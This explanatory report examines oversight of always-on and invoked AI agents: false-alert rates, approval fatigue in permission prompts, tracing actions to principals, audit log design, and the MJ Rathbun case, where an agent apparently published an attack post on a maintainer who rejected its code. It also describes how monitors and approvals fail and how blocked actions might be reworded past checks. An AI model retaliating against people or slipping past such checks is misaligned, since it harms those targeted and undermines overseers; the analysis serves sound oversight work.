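An agent that checks often can send mostly false alerts even if each check is quite accurate. Suppose the workshop's agent makes 48 checks a day, and the owner needs an alert on only one of them. The agent's hit rate is 95%, meaning that it sends an alert on 95% of the checks where the owner needs one. Its false-alarm rate is 5%, meaning that it also sends an alert on 5% of the checks where the owner doesn't need one.

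On average, the one real need produces 0.95 correct alerts a day, and the other 47 checks produce 47 × 0.05 = 2.35 false ones. The owner therefore gets 3.3 alerts a day, of which about 29% (0.95 / 3.3) are correct.

| Assumptions | Correct alerts per day | False alerts per day | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 checks, one real need a day | 0.95 | 2.35 | 29% |
| The same, with a hit rate of 100% | 1.00 | 2.35 | 30% |
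| The same, with 28 checks a day | 0.95 | 1.35 | 41% |
| The same, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% | 0.95 | 0.24 | 80% |
| 48 checks a day, one real need a week | 0.14 | 2.39 | 5% |

When real needs are rare, even a good agent's alerts are usually wrong, because most of its checks have nothing to find and some of those still trigger an alert. Catching every real need would barely raise the share of alerts that are correct, but cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its original level would make four in five correct. This matters for oversight because the incidents an overseer worries about most are rare.

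An alert with a 29% chance of being right may still be worth sending, because in the earlier example asking was worthwhile above 20%, while acting required 95%. But that calculation assumed that the owner attends to every question. After a week with about 23 alerts, about 16 of them false, the owner might start to open only half. The share of real needs that reach the owner would then fall from 95% to less than 48%, even though the agent has not changed.

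In psychologists' studies of vigilance, people watching for rare signals tend to miss more of them as the watch goes on. People also tend to check a machine less carefully because it is usually right, which psychologists call automation complacency. An ambient agent can cause both problems. Its owner learns to ignore messages after frequent false alerts, and has little reason to check the next reply after a long run of correct ones.

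Someone who calls an agent only when they need something gets no such stream of alerts, but they also get no warning about an email they haven't noticed. Kaur and colleagues' main argument for proactive help is that people can't ask about something they don't know they are missing. The workshop's owner might accept two false alerts a day to hear about a cancelled delivery in time.

### How carefully people approve

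Invoked agents can also send too many alerts. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked for permission before it ran commands or changed files, which could mean dozens or hundreds of requests in a day. Anthropic calls it approval fatigue when people get so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests, up from 93% in the company's earlier account.

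Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To find out whether people would notice a harmful request, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

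The testers may have clicked more freely than they would at work, because they used a prepared environment where a mistake could not damage their own projects. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within sessions, since the stakes were low from the start, and the decline fits the research on vigilance. Even early in the sessions, before they had much time to tire, about five testers in six approved the command.

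These figures weaken the case for asking. Suppose the workshop's owner approves every wanted reply but, like the testers, rejects only 13.6% of the unwanted ones. Asking about an unwanted reply then has an expected loss of about 3.66, which combines 0.2 for the interruption with an 86.4% chance of losing 4. With these values, asking is never the best choice. The agent does better to act when the chance that the reply is wanted is above 80% and stay silent when it is below, as it would if it could not ask. Asking becomes worthwhile only if the owner rejects more than a quarter of the unwanted replies.

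Permission requests also lead people to grant broader permissions. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off Claude Code's permission checks or told it not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Anyone judging by the default setting alone would greatly overestimate how closely people supervised these sessions.

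Anthropic responded by handing most of these decisions to an automated check called auto mode, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans on 14 August 2026. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that confirmation fatigue is real but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, the check missed 17%. At the time, the company described auto mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

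People look more closely at some requests than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but 3% of its requests for individual permissions. A plan sets out what the agent intends to do and gives the user something to disagree with, whereas a permission request may show a single technical command in the middle of the work. Users probably reject some plans because they are poor rather than dangerous, so the two rates do not measure the same kind of caution. Still, they suggest that people think more about a few substantial decisions than about a long series of small ones.

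### Do people who invoke an agent supervise it better?

Someone who has just made a request knows what they wanted and can stop the agent when it goes wrong. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, which covers late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with every action automatically approved in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

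Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary. This is plausible, and the experienced users' approach resembles the "on-the-loop" role that Chase proposed. But many interruptions have little to do with catching unauthorised actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), and in another 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures suggest that experienced users are often present and paying some attention, but they don't measure how many harmful actions those users would notice.

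Supervision also decreased as tasks became more complex. In a broader sample of Anthropic's customers, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many. An invoked agent with a day's work may therefore get less supervision than one that makes a single small edit, even though both started with a human request.

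The same study includes some ambient work. Claude rated tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how independently the agent appeared to operate. Routine "heartbeat" status checks scored 8.0 for autonomy but only 1.1 for risk. Monitoring email and alerting people to urgent messages scored 7.5 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. Early ambient agents of these kinds mostly watched and reported, so they needed less supervision than an agent that changes a company's software. However, the ratings cover single actions and predate Dots and Muse, which can place orders and negotiate.

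The evidence supports only a limited advantage for invoked agents. A person watching a run can interrupt it, while nobody is there to interrupt the workshop's agent at 02:30. But that person provides little protection if they approve each request without reading it, and none after they walk away. In those cases, both designs may depend on the same safeguards, such as automated monitors and limits on what the agent can do.

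An ambient agent could get more careful answers if it asked less often. After 50 requests in one session, the testers caught only 5% of dangerous commands. At 3.3 alerts a day, the workshop's owner would take about 15 days to see that many requests. The experiment measured fatigue only within a session, so it is unknown whether spreading the requests out would make them less tiring. The owner would also see each request without having watched the work that led to it.

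For an ambient agent, the closest equivalent to reviewing a plan is setting up a job. The owner can read the schedule, the instruction and the list of tools at that point, and may well change them. That one decision covers every run until someone changes the job.

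## Tracing an action to the person or event behind it

When an agent's action causes trouble, someone has to trace it back to the decision that allowed it. Suppose a driver brings the timber on Thursday, finds the workshop closed, and takes it away again. The workshop's bookkeeper finds an email from the owner's address accepting delivery on Thursday, and wants to know who agreed to it.

### The chain behind one email

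The bookkeeper has to trace the action, here the email, back through the run, the trigger and the permission to the principal.

| Link | Owner asks at 10:00 on Monday | Agent wakes at 02:30 on Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| Action | An email that accepts Thursday | The same email |
| Run | The session the owner opened | One of up to 48 checks that day |
| Trigger | The owner's typed request | A timer |
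| Permission | Access to the mailbox, plus the request itself | Access to the mailbox, plus an instruction from months ago |
| Principal | The owner, who wanted Thursday | The owner, who had not read the supplier's email |

On Monday, one typed request shows who asked for the action, why, and when. On Sunday, the agent acted on permission the owner had given months earlier, a clock started the run, and an outsider's email supplied the content.

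To find out which of these caused the reply, the bookkeeper can ask what would have happened without each one. Without the run at 02:30, the run at 03:00 would have found the same email and probably sent the same answer, so the timer explains little beyond when the reply was sent. If any one of the supplier's email, the standing instruction or the mailbox access had been missing, there would have been no reply. The supplier's email was necessary on Monday too, but by then the owner had read it and made a decision.

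A trigger can also come from an earlier run of the agent. Anthropic describes always-on agents as deciding "how and when to act across many sessions", and an agent that decides when to act may set its own timers. If the agent had set a timer on Friday to follow up with the supplier, the bookkeeper would also have to trace Friday's run, and keep tracing back until they found a person or an outside event.

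*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures of how well records support this tracing. Completeness is the share of actions for which an investigator can recover the whole chain, and depth is the average number of links recovered. Suppose the workshop's records identify the action, run and trigger for all of 100 emails, but the permission and principal for only 40. The average depth is then 3.8 links out of five, but completeness is only 40%.

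### When the agent uses its owner's account

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that a service uses to recognise an account. An agent often uses its owner's credentials, so other systems attribute its actions to the owner. This happens with Claude Code's scheduled tasks (formerly called routines). Code changes carry the user's GitHub name, Slack messages come from the user's linked account, and Anthropic says anything else the task does through these connections will "appear as you".

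The supplier sees the owner's address in both versions of the workshop example. On Monday this hardly matters, because the owner agreed to Thursday and the agent only typed the message. On Sunday the supplier believes the owner has agreed, but the owner has not seen the question. The recipients of a false police tip, discussed later, also could not tell that a machine had written it.

Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, explain why existing systems are bad at tracing an action to its source. Online services mostly identify accounts, and their logs connect actions to credentials, internet addresses and login sessions. That worked fairly well when a person or a simple script was behind each account. An agent can log in once and then take thousands of actions, sometimes for several principals. Even an administrator may not know whether a person, an agent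 or both together took a given action.

The owner's memory helps trace the action on Monday, but on Sunday the owner would say "I never sent that", as would the victim of a stolen password. The bookkeeper can't tell the agent from an intruder by the sender's address. An owner who regrets an email they typed themselves can also blame the agent.

### When a timer's prompt looks like the owner's message

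The bookkeeper might next open the agent's transcript. Transcripts normally label each message by role so that the model can distinguish the user's words from its own and from tool results. But in July 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the software sent the prompt for its heartbeat, the forerunner of the Proactive check, word for word as the user message, so the prompt carried the user's label. The software flagged the run as a heartbeat only internally.

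OpenClaw's developers wrote the default prompt, which told the agent to read and follow its checklist. An owner who kept the default had therefore not written the message that appeared under their name. OpenClaw's chat history hid these prompts, so an alert appeared there with no request before it. The underlying transcript could still contain the prompt, which would look like a request the user had made at 02:30.

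The software had the information to distinguish heartbeats from real messages. It used the time of the last real message to decide when a conversation had gone idle, so heartbeats alone did not keep the conversation open. But a reader needed the internal flag as well as the transcript to tell which messages were heartbeats. Repeated prompts in Hermes also carry the user's label.

Mislabelling the source of a message can affect what an agent does as well as how people later explain it. If an agent has asked for permission and a timer's prompt to continue outstanding work then arrives labelled as a user message, the model may take it as a yes. Anthropic tries to prevent this in its scheduled tasks. When a trigger fires, the model treats the saved prompt as its assignment but not as live input from the user, so the prompt can't count as consent to anything during the run. According to Anthropic,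 the trigger shows only that an authorised session on the account stored the prompt in advance.

Even an accurately labelled timer prompt may point to text whose author is unclear. The heartbeat's checklist was an ordinary file that the agent could edit at the owner's request, and OpenClaw suggested a line owners could add to let the agent update a stale checklist by itself. If the file contains the words "accept small delivery changes", the bookkeeper needs earlier versions of the file to find out whether the owner or the agent added them.

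### When one run has several triggers

OpenClaw's heartbeat could also combine several jobs, since the software put whichever tasks were due into a single prompt. If an owner listed an inbox check every 30 minutes and a calendar check every two hours, and the two schedules lined up, 12 of the day's 48 runs would do both. Other programs could queue events for the next heartbeat, and a finished background task could trigger it early.

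Suppose the run at 02:30 covers the inbox, the calendar and a notice that a stock count has finished. The agent moves the delivery to Thursday in the calendar. It may have done so because of the supplier's email, because the calendar check found that Tuesday was full, or because the stock count showed that there was no hurry. "Timer, 02:30" is a correct entry for the trigger in all three cases, so it doesn't identify the reason. The order of the agent's steps is a clue but not proof, because the model had all three tasks in its context from the start.

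One event can also start several runs. If someone sent OpenClaw an urgent event without naming a session, every agent with its own heartbeat settings woke immediately, so a workshop with two such agents might send the supplier two replies.

Anthropic opens a new session for each GitHub event, so two updates to the same piece of code produce two independent sessions. This makes it easy to match a session to its event. But neither session has the other's work in its context, which matters when the second event corrects the first.

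Invoked runs can have the same problem. If the owner types "deal with my inbox" and the agent answers 20 emails, the trigger is clear, but it doesn't explain any individual reply. Batching makes attribution harder in either design, although an ambient agent that runs on a timer is more likely to work in batches routinely.

### Names for the agent, its principal and its trigger

The simplest remedy for borrowed credentials is to give the agent its own account. If the workshop's agent wrote from its own address, the supplier would know that software had sent the reply and might call to confirm an expensive change. The bookkeeper could also immediately tell the agent's emails from the owner's. But an account in the agent's name can't always be traced to a person, since anyone can open one under an invented name.

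A delegation token addresses this by naming both the agent and its principal in one credential. A trusted service signs a statement that a particular agent may act for a particular person within set limits, and other systems can check the signature before they accept a request. South and colleagues proposed a token of this kind in 2025, with the limits in machine-readable form. Nian and colleagues, who discuss the proposal, object that such tokens cover the authorisation but not the run that follows. In the workshop, a token could prove that the owner had allowed the agent to answer suppliers, but not that a timer started the run or that an outsider proposed Thursday.

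Tokens also become harder to follow when agents hand work to each other. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that passes a task to a second agent, which chooses a third-party add-on, which calls an outside service. If the log shows only the second agent's call, an investigator can see who executed it but not who started the task or why that add-on was involved. Nian and colleagues note that monitoring software tends to record the immediate executor more reliably than anything earlier in the chain.

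Agent identifiers are meant for outsiders, who can't see a company's tokens or logs. Like a number plate, an identifier on an email or a code contribution would let the recipient report the agent to someone who can look up its owner. Tang and Saadé recommend keeping a record of each agent's origin, authority and circumstances of operation, and compare it to the component lists that software makers already publish. Identifiers depend on operators registering honestly and on platforms refusing agents that have none, and someone who wants to stay hidden will present the agent as a person.

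When another program starts one of Anthropic's scheduled tasks, it can send text, such as an error report, that could be mistaken for the owner's instructions. The software wraps this text in a block that labels it as untrusted and directs the model to ignore any instructions inside unless the saved prompt specifies otherwise. An investigator can then distinguish the owner's instructions from the text that arrived with the trigger. However, the label does not identify the sender, and Anthropic acknowledges that anyone who holds the secret token for starting the task can send text.

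If all these labels are missing, an auditor may still be able to identify an agent from its text. Nian and colleagues describe a method that slightly biases each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, so that an auditor who holds the keys can work out which agent wrote which passage. In tests with groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test that removed all agent identifiers, it identified the right agent in only 22% to 24% of cases, compared with at most 4% for other methods. The method works only if someone has built this bias into the agents beforehand, and it doesn't show who owns an agent or what triggered it.

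### Tracing one detail of an action

Even with a complete transcript, the bookkeeper may have to search through dozens of emails, notes and tool results from a long run. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method that starts from a specific question about an action. In the paper's example, an airline's agent cancels a reservation. Someone who asks which policy governed the cancellation should get the airline's rule, and someone who asks where the reservation number came from should get the customer's message.

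The bookkeeper could use the method in the same way. Asking why the agent could accept a new date should lead to the owner's standing instruction, and asking where Thursday came from should lead to the supplier's email.

1. It describes an alternative action without the detail in question, such as answering the supplier without committing to Thursday.
2. A small language model reads the transcript and then a choice between the real action and the alternative. The method measures how strongly the model prefers the real one, and repeats this with the labels swapped so that they don't affect the result.
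3. It calculates how sensitive that preference is to each word in the transcript.
4. It gives extra weight to words that are related to the question.
5. It combines the weights within each message or tool result and ranks these as possible sources.

For a word with sensitivity s and similarity r to the question, the weight is

w = s × exp(r / τ)

where τ is a setting that controls how much the question matters. Suppose two words are equally sensitive, but their similarities to the question are 0.3 and 0.1. With τ at 0.1, the more relevant word gets about 7.4 times the weight of the other. With τ at 1, it gets only about 1.2 times the weight. To score a whole message, the method adds up the weights and divides by the square root of the number of words, so that a long email doesn't win merely because it is long.

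The small model can be different from the one that ran the agent, so the method works even when a company keeps its model private. The full system uses three small models. If all three rank the same message first, the system picks that message. If they disagree, another language model chooses from their top candidates.

Liu and colleagues built a test of 1,396 questions about the policy behind an action, the origin of a detail, the spread of a failure or the source of unsafe behaviour. On the 1,041 questions in the main evaluation, the system found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best competitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole transcript. Stronger models existed by September 2026, so this lead doesn't show that the system would beat the best of them. The system recovered the exact set of steps between source and action in only about 30% of cases.

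The ranking depends on the question. In one experiment, the researchers changed only the question and kept the 40 transcripts and actions the same. They scored the rankings on a scale where 1 means the right source always came first and 0.5 means it always came second. The score was 0.67 with the original question, 0.51 with a vaguer one and 0.36 with a question about something else. Finding the cause of a failure proved harder than tracing a detail. On an older test of finding the step that made a task go wrong, the method picked the exact step in 24% of automatically generated cases and 16% of hand-made ones.

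The system is wrong in more than a third of cases, which is too often to rely on it in a disciplinary hearing, but it may still help someone decide which of 40 messages to read first. All the interactions in the new test were simulated, and each question had exactly one correct source, so the test was simpler than a real inbox. Liu and colleagues stress that the method traces evidence in the visible history. It doesn't show what happened inside the model or assign responsibility to anyone.

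The restriction to visible history matters more for ambient agents because more of the chain lies outside the transcript. The method can't identify the settings page where the owner gave the agent access to the mailbox months ago. It also repeats any false labels in the transcript. If the software stored a timer's prompt as a user message, the method might correctly pick that message as the reason the agent checked the inbox, but the bookkeeper would conclude that the owner had asked for the check at 02:30.

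### The case of MJ Rathbun

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the widely used Python charting library matplotlib, had to trace an agent without its transcript. A GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to make the library faster, and Shambaugh closed the proposal. The account replied with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh, as Willison (2026) reported on 12 February. The post, about 1,100 words long and signed by "MJ Rathbun", accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, which called the post's writer an "alleged AI agent".

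With help from a reader, Robert Lehmann, Shambaugh collected the account's public GitHub activity and found that MJ Rathbun had been active at regular intervals, day and night, from a Tuesday evening to the following Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into this 59-hour stretch. Such steady activity is good evidence that software was doing the work, since hardly anyone posts like that for 59 hours. It is much weaker evidence about who decided on the attack, because an operator can send a running agent a short message at any time. Shambaugh also looked for clues in the times of day, but these mostly reflected when the people MJ Rathbun was answering were awake.

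To find the operator, Shambaugh asked people who ran OpenClaw agents to check whether MJ Rathbun was theirs. The operator could come forward anonymously but would have to prove ownership by sending Shambaugh a unique key, then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts.

*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* recounts that the agent's operator came forward in a statement on the agent's blog, describing a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw in an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no one company could see everything the agent did. They had told the agent to set up and manage its own timed reminders for almost everything, such as checking for mentions and answering comments. When it reported a comment, they usually replied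 with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

If this is accurate, MJ Rathbun was an ambient agent, and the chain behind the attack resembled the workshop's on Sunday. The operator had granted permission earlier, a timer probably started the run, and Shambaugh's refusal supplied the content. The evidence for these links varies greatly in strength. GitHub's data and the blog show what the agent did and when. The post on the blog shows that the person who came forward could publish there. Everything about the triggers and instructions comes from that person, whose name was not public. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but did not publish them because they might start a witch hunt.

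The statement is also unclear on the most important point, which is whether the operator directed the attack. The operator wrote that they had not instructed the agent to attack Shambaugh, but the same sentence continues "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The context suggests that a "not" is missing. The agent's own account was inconsistent too. In one comment it mentioned guidance from its operator, but it also described itself as its own operator.

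Another piece of evidence was the agent's "soul document", the file that describes an OpenClaw agent's character. This one described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained an instruction not to stand down and an invitation to edit the file. The operator said they did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. Spelling mistakes suggest that a person wrote parts of the file, while other lines read like a model's work. Without the file's history, nobody outside could tell how much of the character the operator had chosen.

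Shambaugh estimated how likely each explanation was:

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval | 75% | Long posts in quick succession, invented facts, an apology afterwards, and no further attacks |
| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% | An anonymous operator, no private logs, and six days of silence |
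| There was no agent, only a person pretending | 5% | No earlier case of this kind, and many people posing as bots on a social network for agents |

These judgements are Shambaugh's alone, and he was the target of the attack. He sets out the evidence against the explanation he favours, including the operator's interest in playing down their part. In a comment on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), Daniel Feenberg was more sceptical, arguing that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt. The operator's records might have settled this, but only the operator could release them.

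The case shows the limit of giving an agent its own accounts. Nobody mistook MJ Rathbun for its owner, but its accounts did not reveal who the owner was. Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable, let people trace them to their owners, and require platforms to enforce this. Shambaugh doubts that self-regulation by the large AI companies would be enough, because people can run openly available models on their own computers. Shambaugh could only ask the operator to shut the agent down and GitHub to keep the account as a public record.

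### Causes and responsibility

Causal attribution identifies what produced an action. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame for it, and legal responsibility concerns who must answer for the harm, for example by paying compensation. Shambaugh's decision to close the proposal probably helped cause the attack, just as the supplier's email helped cause the workshop's reply, but neither Shambaugh nor the supplier did anything wrong.

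Blame depends largely on what people intended, what they could foresee and what they could control. If MJ Rathbun's operator ordered the attack, they are to blame for a deliberate act. If they did not, they still told an agent with a combative character to answer strangers without asking first, and they kept it running for six days after the attack. That looks like negligence, even if the agent wrote some of the combative lines itself. Shambaugh thinks which explanation is true matters less than many people assume, because either way someone can now produce personal attacks cheaply and without being traced.

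Feenberg compared an AI system to a typewriter, which can't take responsibility for anything, and concluded that the human should bear any blame. The conclusion is reasonable, but someone who types a letter knows what it says, while an operator may not have read the agent's post. Blaming the operator for its contents therefore requires arguing that they should have read the post or should not have let the agent publish it unread.

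Tang and Saadé list several parties the law could hold liable for an agent's action: the developer, the platform that hosts the agent, the organisation that deploys it, the principal it acts for, and anyone who manipulates it. Liability usually depends on whether someone could foresee the harm, authorised the action and had control. Each of these is harder to establish when an agent chooses its own steps, and the agent itself has no intent that courts recognise. Tang and Saadé conclude that existing law on contracts, negligence and defective products offers only partial guidance.

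They do see limited tolerance for blaming suppliers. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, signalled in a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid that large organisations can't escape responsibility by pointing to a vendor's technology, though that case was not about agents. Some experts Tang and Saadé consulted would use contracts and technical limits to settle responsibility before anything goes wrong. For example, the workshop might agree with its supplier that the agent's emails can move a delivery but not cancel one.

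As soon as the bookkeeper knows which agent sent the email, they can switch off the inbox check and withdraw its access to the mailbox, even if the owner, the supplier and the software company argue about the cost for months.

### Whether standing jobs hide the person responsible

The person who sets up a standing job may be as easy to identify as someone who types a request. Each of Anthropic's scheduled tasks belongs to one person's account and is not shared with colleagues. One page lists the task's saved prompt, connections and past runs, and each run opens as a full session. If the workshop's inbox check worked this way, the bookkeeper would find the owner's account and exact instruction faster than by searching the owner's chats for Monday's request.

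The MJ Rathbun case is consistent with this view. An anonymous account and private records hid the operator, and people who use invoked agents can have both. If the operator had typed "write an attack on this man" into a chat window and posted the result from the same account, Shambaugh would have known no more about who the operator was. Timers mainly made it harder to determine what the operator had wanted.

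The argument is strongest when a person wrote the job on their own account, but that is not always the case. OpenClaw's setup creates the Proactive check for its users, who may never have thought about what it should do. MJ Rathbun's operator told the agent to create its own reminders. In a company, one employee may build a shared agent that later acts on another employee's email. In all these cases, an investigator may find a name, but that person may never have read the instruction behind the action.

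## What the audit log records and what it leaves out

The workshop's bookkeeper can trace Sunday's reply to the supplier only as far back as the records go. The agent's transcript helps, but it exists mainly to give the model input for its next step. An audit log is for someone who did not see the agent act and may have no reason to trust the agent or its owner.

### Five conditions for a useful log

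Nian and colleagues set out five conditions that a log must meet before an auditor can reach a sound verdict on an action. For the agent's calendar edit in the 02:30 run, they raise these questions:

- Action recoverability: can someone work out exactly what the agent did? An entry that reads "calendar tool used" covers the edit, but nobody could reconstruct it without the name of the delivery, the old date and the new one.
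- Lifecycle coverage: does the log include the retries, refusals, approvals and handovers around the edit? If the software blocked one attempt and the agent got a reworded one through, the successful edit looks innocent on its own.
- Policy checkability: does the log contain enough to decide whether the edit broke a rule?
- Responsibility attribution: does it preserve the chain from the edit back to the principal?
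- Evidence integrity: could somebody have changed the log afterwards without anyone noticing?

Any one of these can fail while the other four hold. Failures of policy checkability can be easy to miss because checking a log against a rule has three possible results: the agent complied, the agent broke the rule, or the log doesn't contain enough to decide. Suppose the workshop forbids the agent to use the payment tool or move a delivery by more than three days, and requires it to ask before moving a customer's delivery. If the log records only which tools the agent used and when, an auditor can check the payment rule but neither of the delivery rules.

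Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable if it depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contain, however many entries there are. A year of half-hourly checks could add 17,520 runs to the workshop's log without settling whether the agent ever asked before it moved a delivery. Adding an approval field would settle the question for every later run.

The result covers only rules a machine can check, and the workshop's instruction to "deal with routine changes" isn't one. If the owner and the bookkeeper disagreed about an instruction like that, a complete log would at least give them the same facts.

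### A sample record of the 02:30 edit

For the calendar edit, a record that met the five conditions might look like this. The right-hand column compares it with an ordinary chat transcript, meaning the messages, tool calls and tool results that the model reads.

| Field | Sample entry | In an ordinary chat transcript? |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Sunday, 02:31:04, from the software's clock | Missing |
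| Run and step | Inbox and calendar check, sixth run of the day, step 4 | Order of steps only |
| Action | Calendar tool, edit "Timber delivery" | Present |
| Change | From Tuesday to Thursday | New date only, unless the agent looked up the old one |
| Result | Saved at the first attempt | Present |
| Trigger | Half-hourly timer | Missing, or labelled as the owner's message |
| Instruction | "Deal with routine changes", version 2, last edited by the owner in May | Text present, version and editor missing |
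| Source of the new date | Supplier's email of 02:12, marked as coming from outside | Email present, link and marking missing |
| Permission | Calendar editing, granted by the owner in May | Missing |
| Approval | None requested | Missing |
| Person responsible | The workshop's owner | Missing |
| Versions | Model, agent software and calendar tool | Missing |
| Hashes | A code for this record and the code of the previous one | Missing |

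When an agent never asks for approval, the approval field should say "none requested", because a blank could also mean that the software failed to store the answer. Nian and colleagues admit that their measure of lifecycle coverage can't distinguish a step that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest logging the start and end of each stage as separate entries.

If the owner had asked for the edit on Monday, their message would supply several of the details missing from the transcript, but not the versions or the hashes.

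A hash is a short code that a program computes from a text, and any change to the text produces a different code. Each record contains the hash of the one before, so the records form a chain. If someone changed "Thursday" to "Wednesday" in the 02:31 record, its hash would no longer match the copy in the next record. Nian and colleagues rank this kind of log above one that only forbids deletion and below one with digital signatures, which an outsider can verify without relying on the system that wrote the log.

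A hash chain gives little protection against the person who runs the whole system, because that person can change an entry and recalculate every later hash. One remedy is to send the latest hash to someone else at regular intervals. If MJ Rathbun's operator had released private logs in February, Shambaugh would have needed a safeguard like this to know they were the originals.

### What Nian and colleagues measured

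Nian and colleagues scanned six well-known open-source agent projects with a program that looks for security weaknesses in code. The program reported 617 weaknesses and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of cases, a tool accepted text from the model without checking it.

These figures are only indirect evidence about logs. Nian and colleagues reason that a system with unchecked inputs can't produce trustworthy records, and they offer the count as a lower bound on the problem. But the safety of a project's tools doesn't show whether it keeps a thorough log. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) provides more direct evidence by examining the code of ZeroClaw, an open-source agent with a built-in scheduler. Logging commands appeared in 68 of its 200 source files, yet it had no structured audit trail of the agent's actions. An auditor would have had to piece together the agent's conduct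 from messages written for finding bugs. Yu studied only this framework.

In another experiment, Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, their program for keeping better records. Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It writes a signed and hash-chained record of the call and the decision. Across 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. It stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set, but also stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls.

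The delay is the most useful of these results because it means speed is no excuse for not keeping records. It would also be the same at 02:30 as at 10:00. Like other monitoring software, Aegis records little of the chain behind a call. The researchers built all the tools themselves and have not yet fully audited a working system.

### Evidence that disappears between model calls

A log of every tool call can still omit the reason for an action, because much of what shapes an agent's behaviour happens between calls. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses the term "harness" for the software that runs between calls. The harness assembles the text the model reads, shortens the conversation when it grows too long, and moves information in and out of memory.

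Summarising a conversation often removes information from the agent's context. Suppose the owner writes on Saturday that nobody can take deliveries on Thursday, but the harness omits this when it summarises the conversation that night. On Sunday the agent accepts a Thursday delivery. Its tool calls look correct, and it disobeyed no instruction in the summary. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, summaries kept an average of only 17% of users' constraints. Extracting the constraints separately and adding them to the context unchanged preserved most of them.

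Before this happens, OpenClaw can have the agent save lasting facts in a "silent" turn that shows the user no reply, according to OpenClaw. The facts may survive, but the owner doesn't see which ones the agent chose to save.

Memory can also keep a fact but lose the limits on it. A supplier's emailed request to move one delivery might become a note that this supplier sets delivery dates. Shah and Kathrotia call this "authority collapse", since the note carries more authority than the email it came from. Researchers found it in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. When they stored a label with each memory to show what it could authorise, the unauthorised actions stopped.

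Text that the harness has deleted can still affect the agent. The server that runs the model keeps a processed form of the conversation so that it doesn't have to reprocess all of it at each step. If the harness cancels a step and removes it from the transcript, the server may still hold the processed version. In another experiment, this leftover changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases, and an auditor reading the transcript would not find the text that caused the change.

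These losses depend more on how long a session runs and how it handles memory than on what triggers it. A programming agent that works on one request for a day may shorten its context many times. An ambient check that starts with a fresh context every half hour may never need to, though it relies more on stored notes. OpenClaw's default check has both problems, because it runs in the agent's main conversation and makes that conversation longer.

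### Missing approvals and timestamps

Shah and Kathrotia also cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through a monitor, a program that checks events against a set of rules. The logs rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps, so the monitor could not check rules that depend on earlier events, such as "send this only after the owner has agreed". It could do little more than flag risky types of action. It caught most attack chains but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

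Approvals are especially important for unattended work. If the workshop's owner once answered "Always allow", Sunday's run may contain no approval because none was needed. Unless the log includes that earlier answer, an auditor can't tell whether the agent had permission or skipped the question. Shah and Kathrotia would store each approval outside the conversation, with an identifier and a count of how many times the software has used it. The count would also show whether one "yes" led to several actions after a crash and a retry.

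They propose a hash-chained record each time information moves between the model's context, the session history, memory and the outside world. It would hold:

- the time, the step and the hash of the previous record;
- who or what acted, for whom, and under which approval;
- what went in and what came out, with labels for where each piece came from and how far to trust it;
- the checks that the harness made, and the constraints in force;
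- for actions and cancelled steps, the saved state of the agent, its surroundings and the model's server.

The harness writes these records because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The agent must not be able to edit them.

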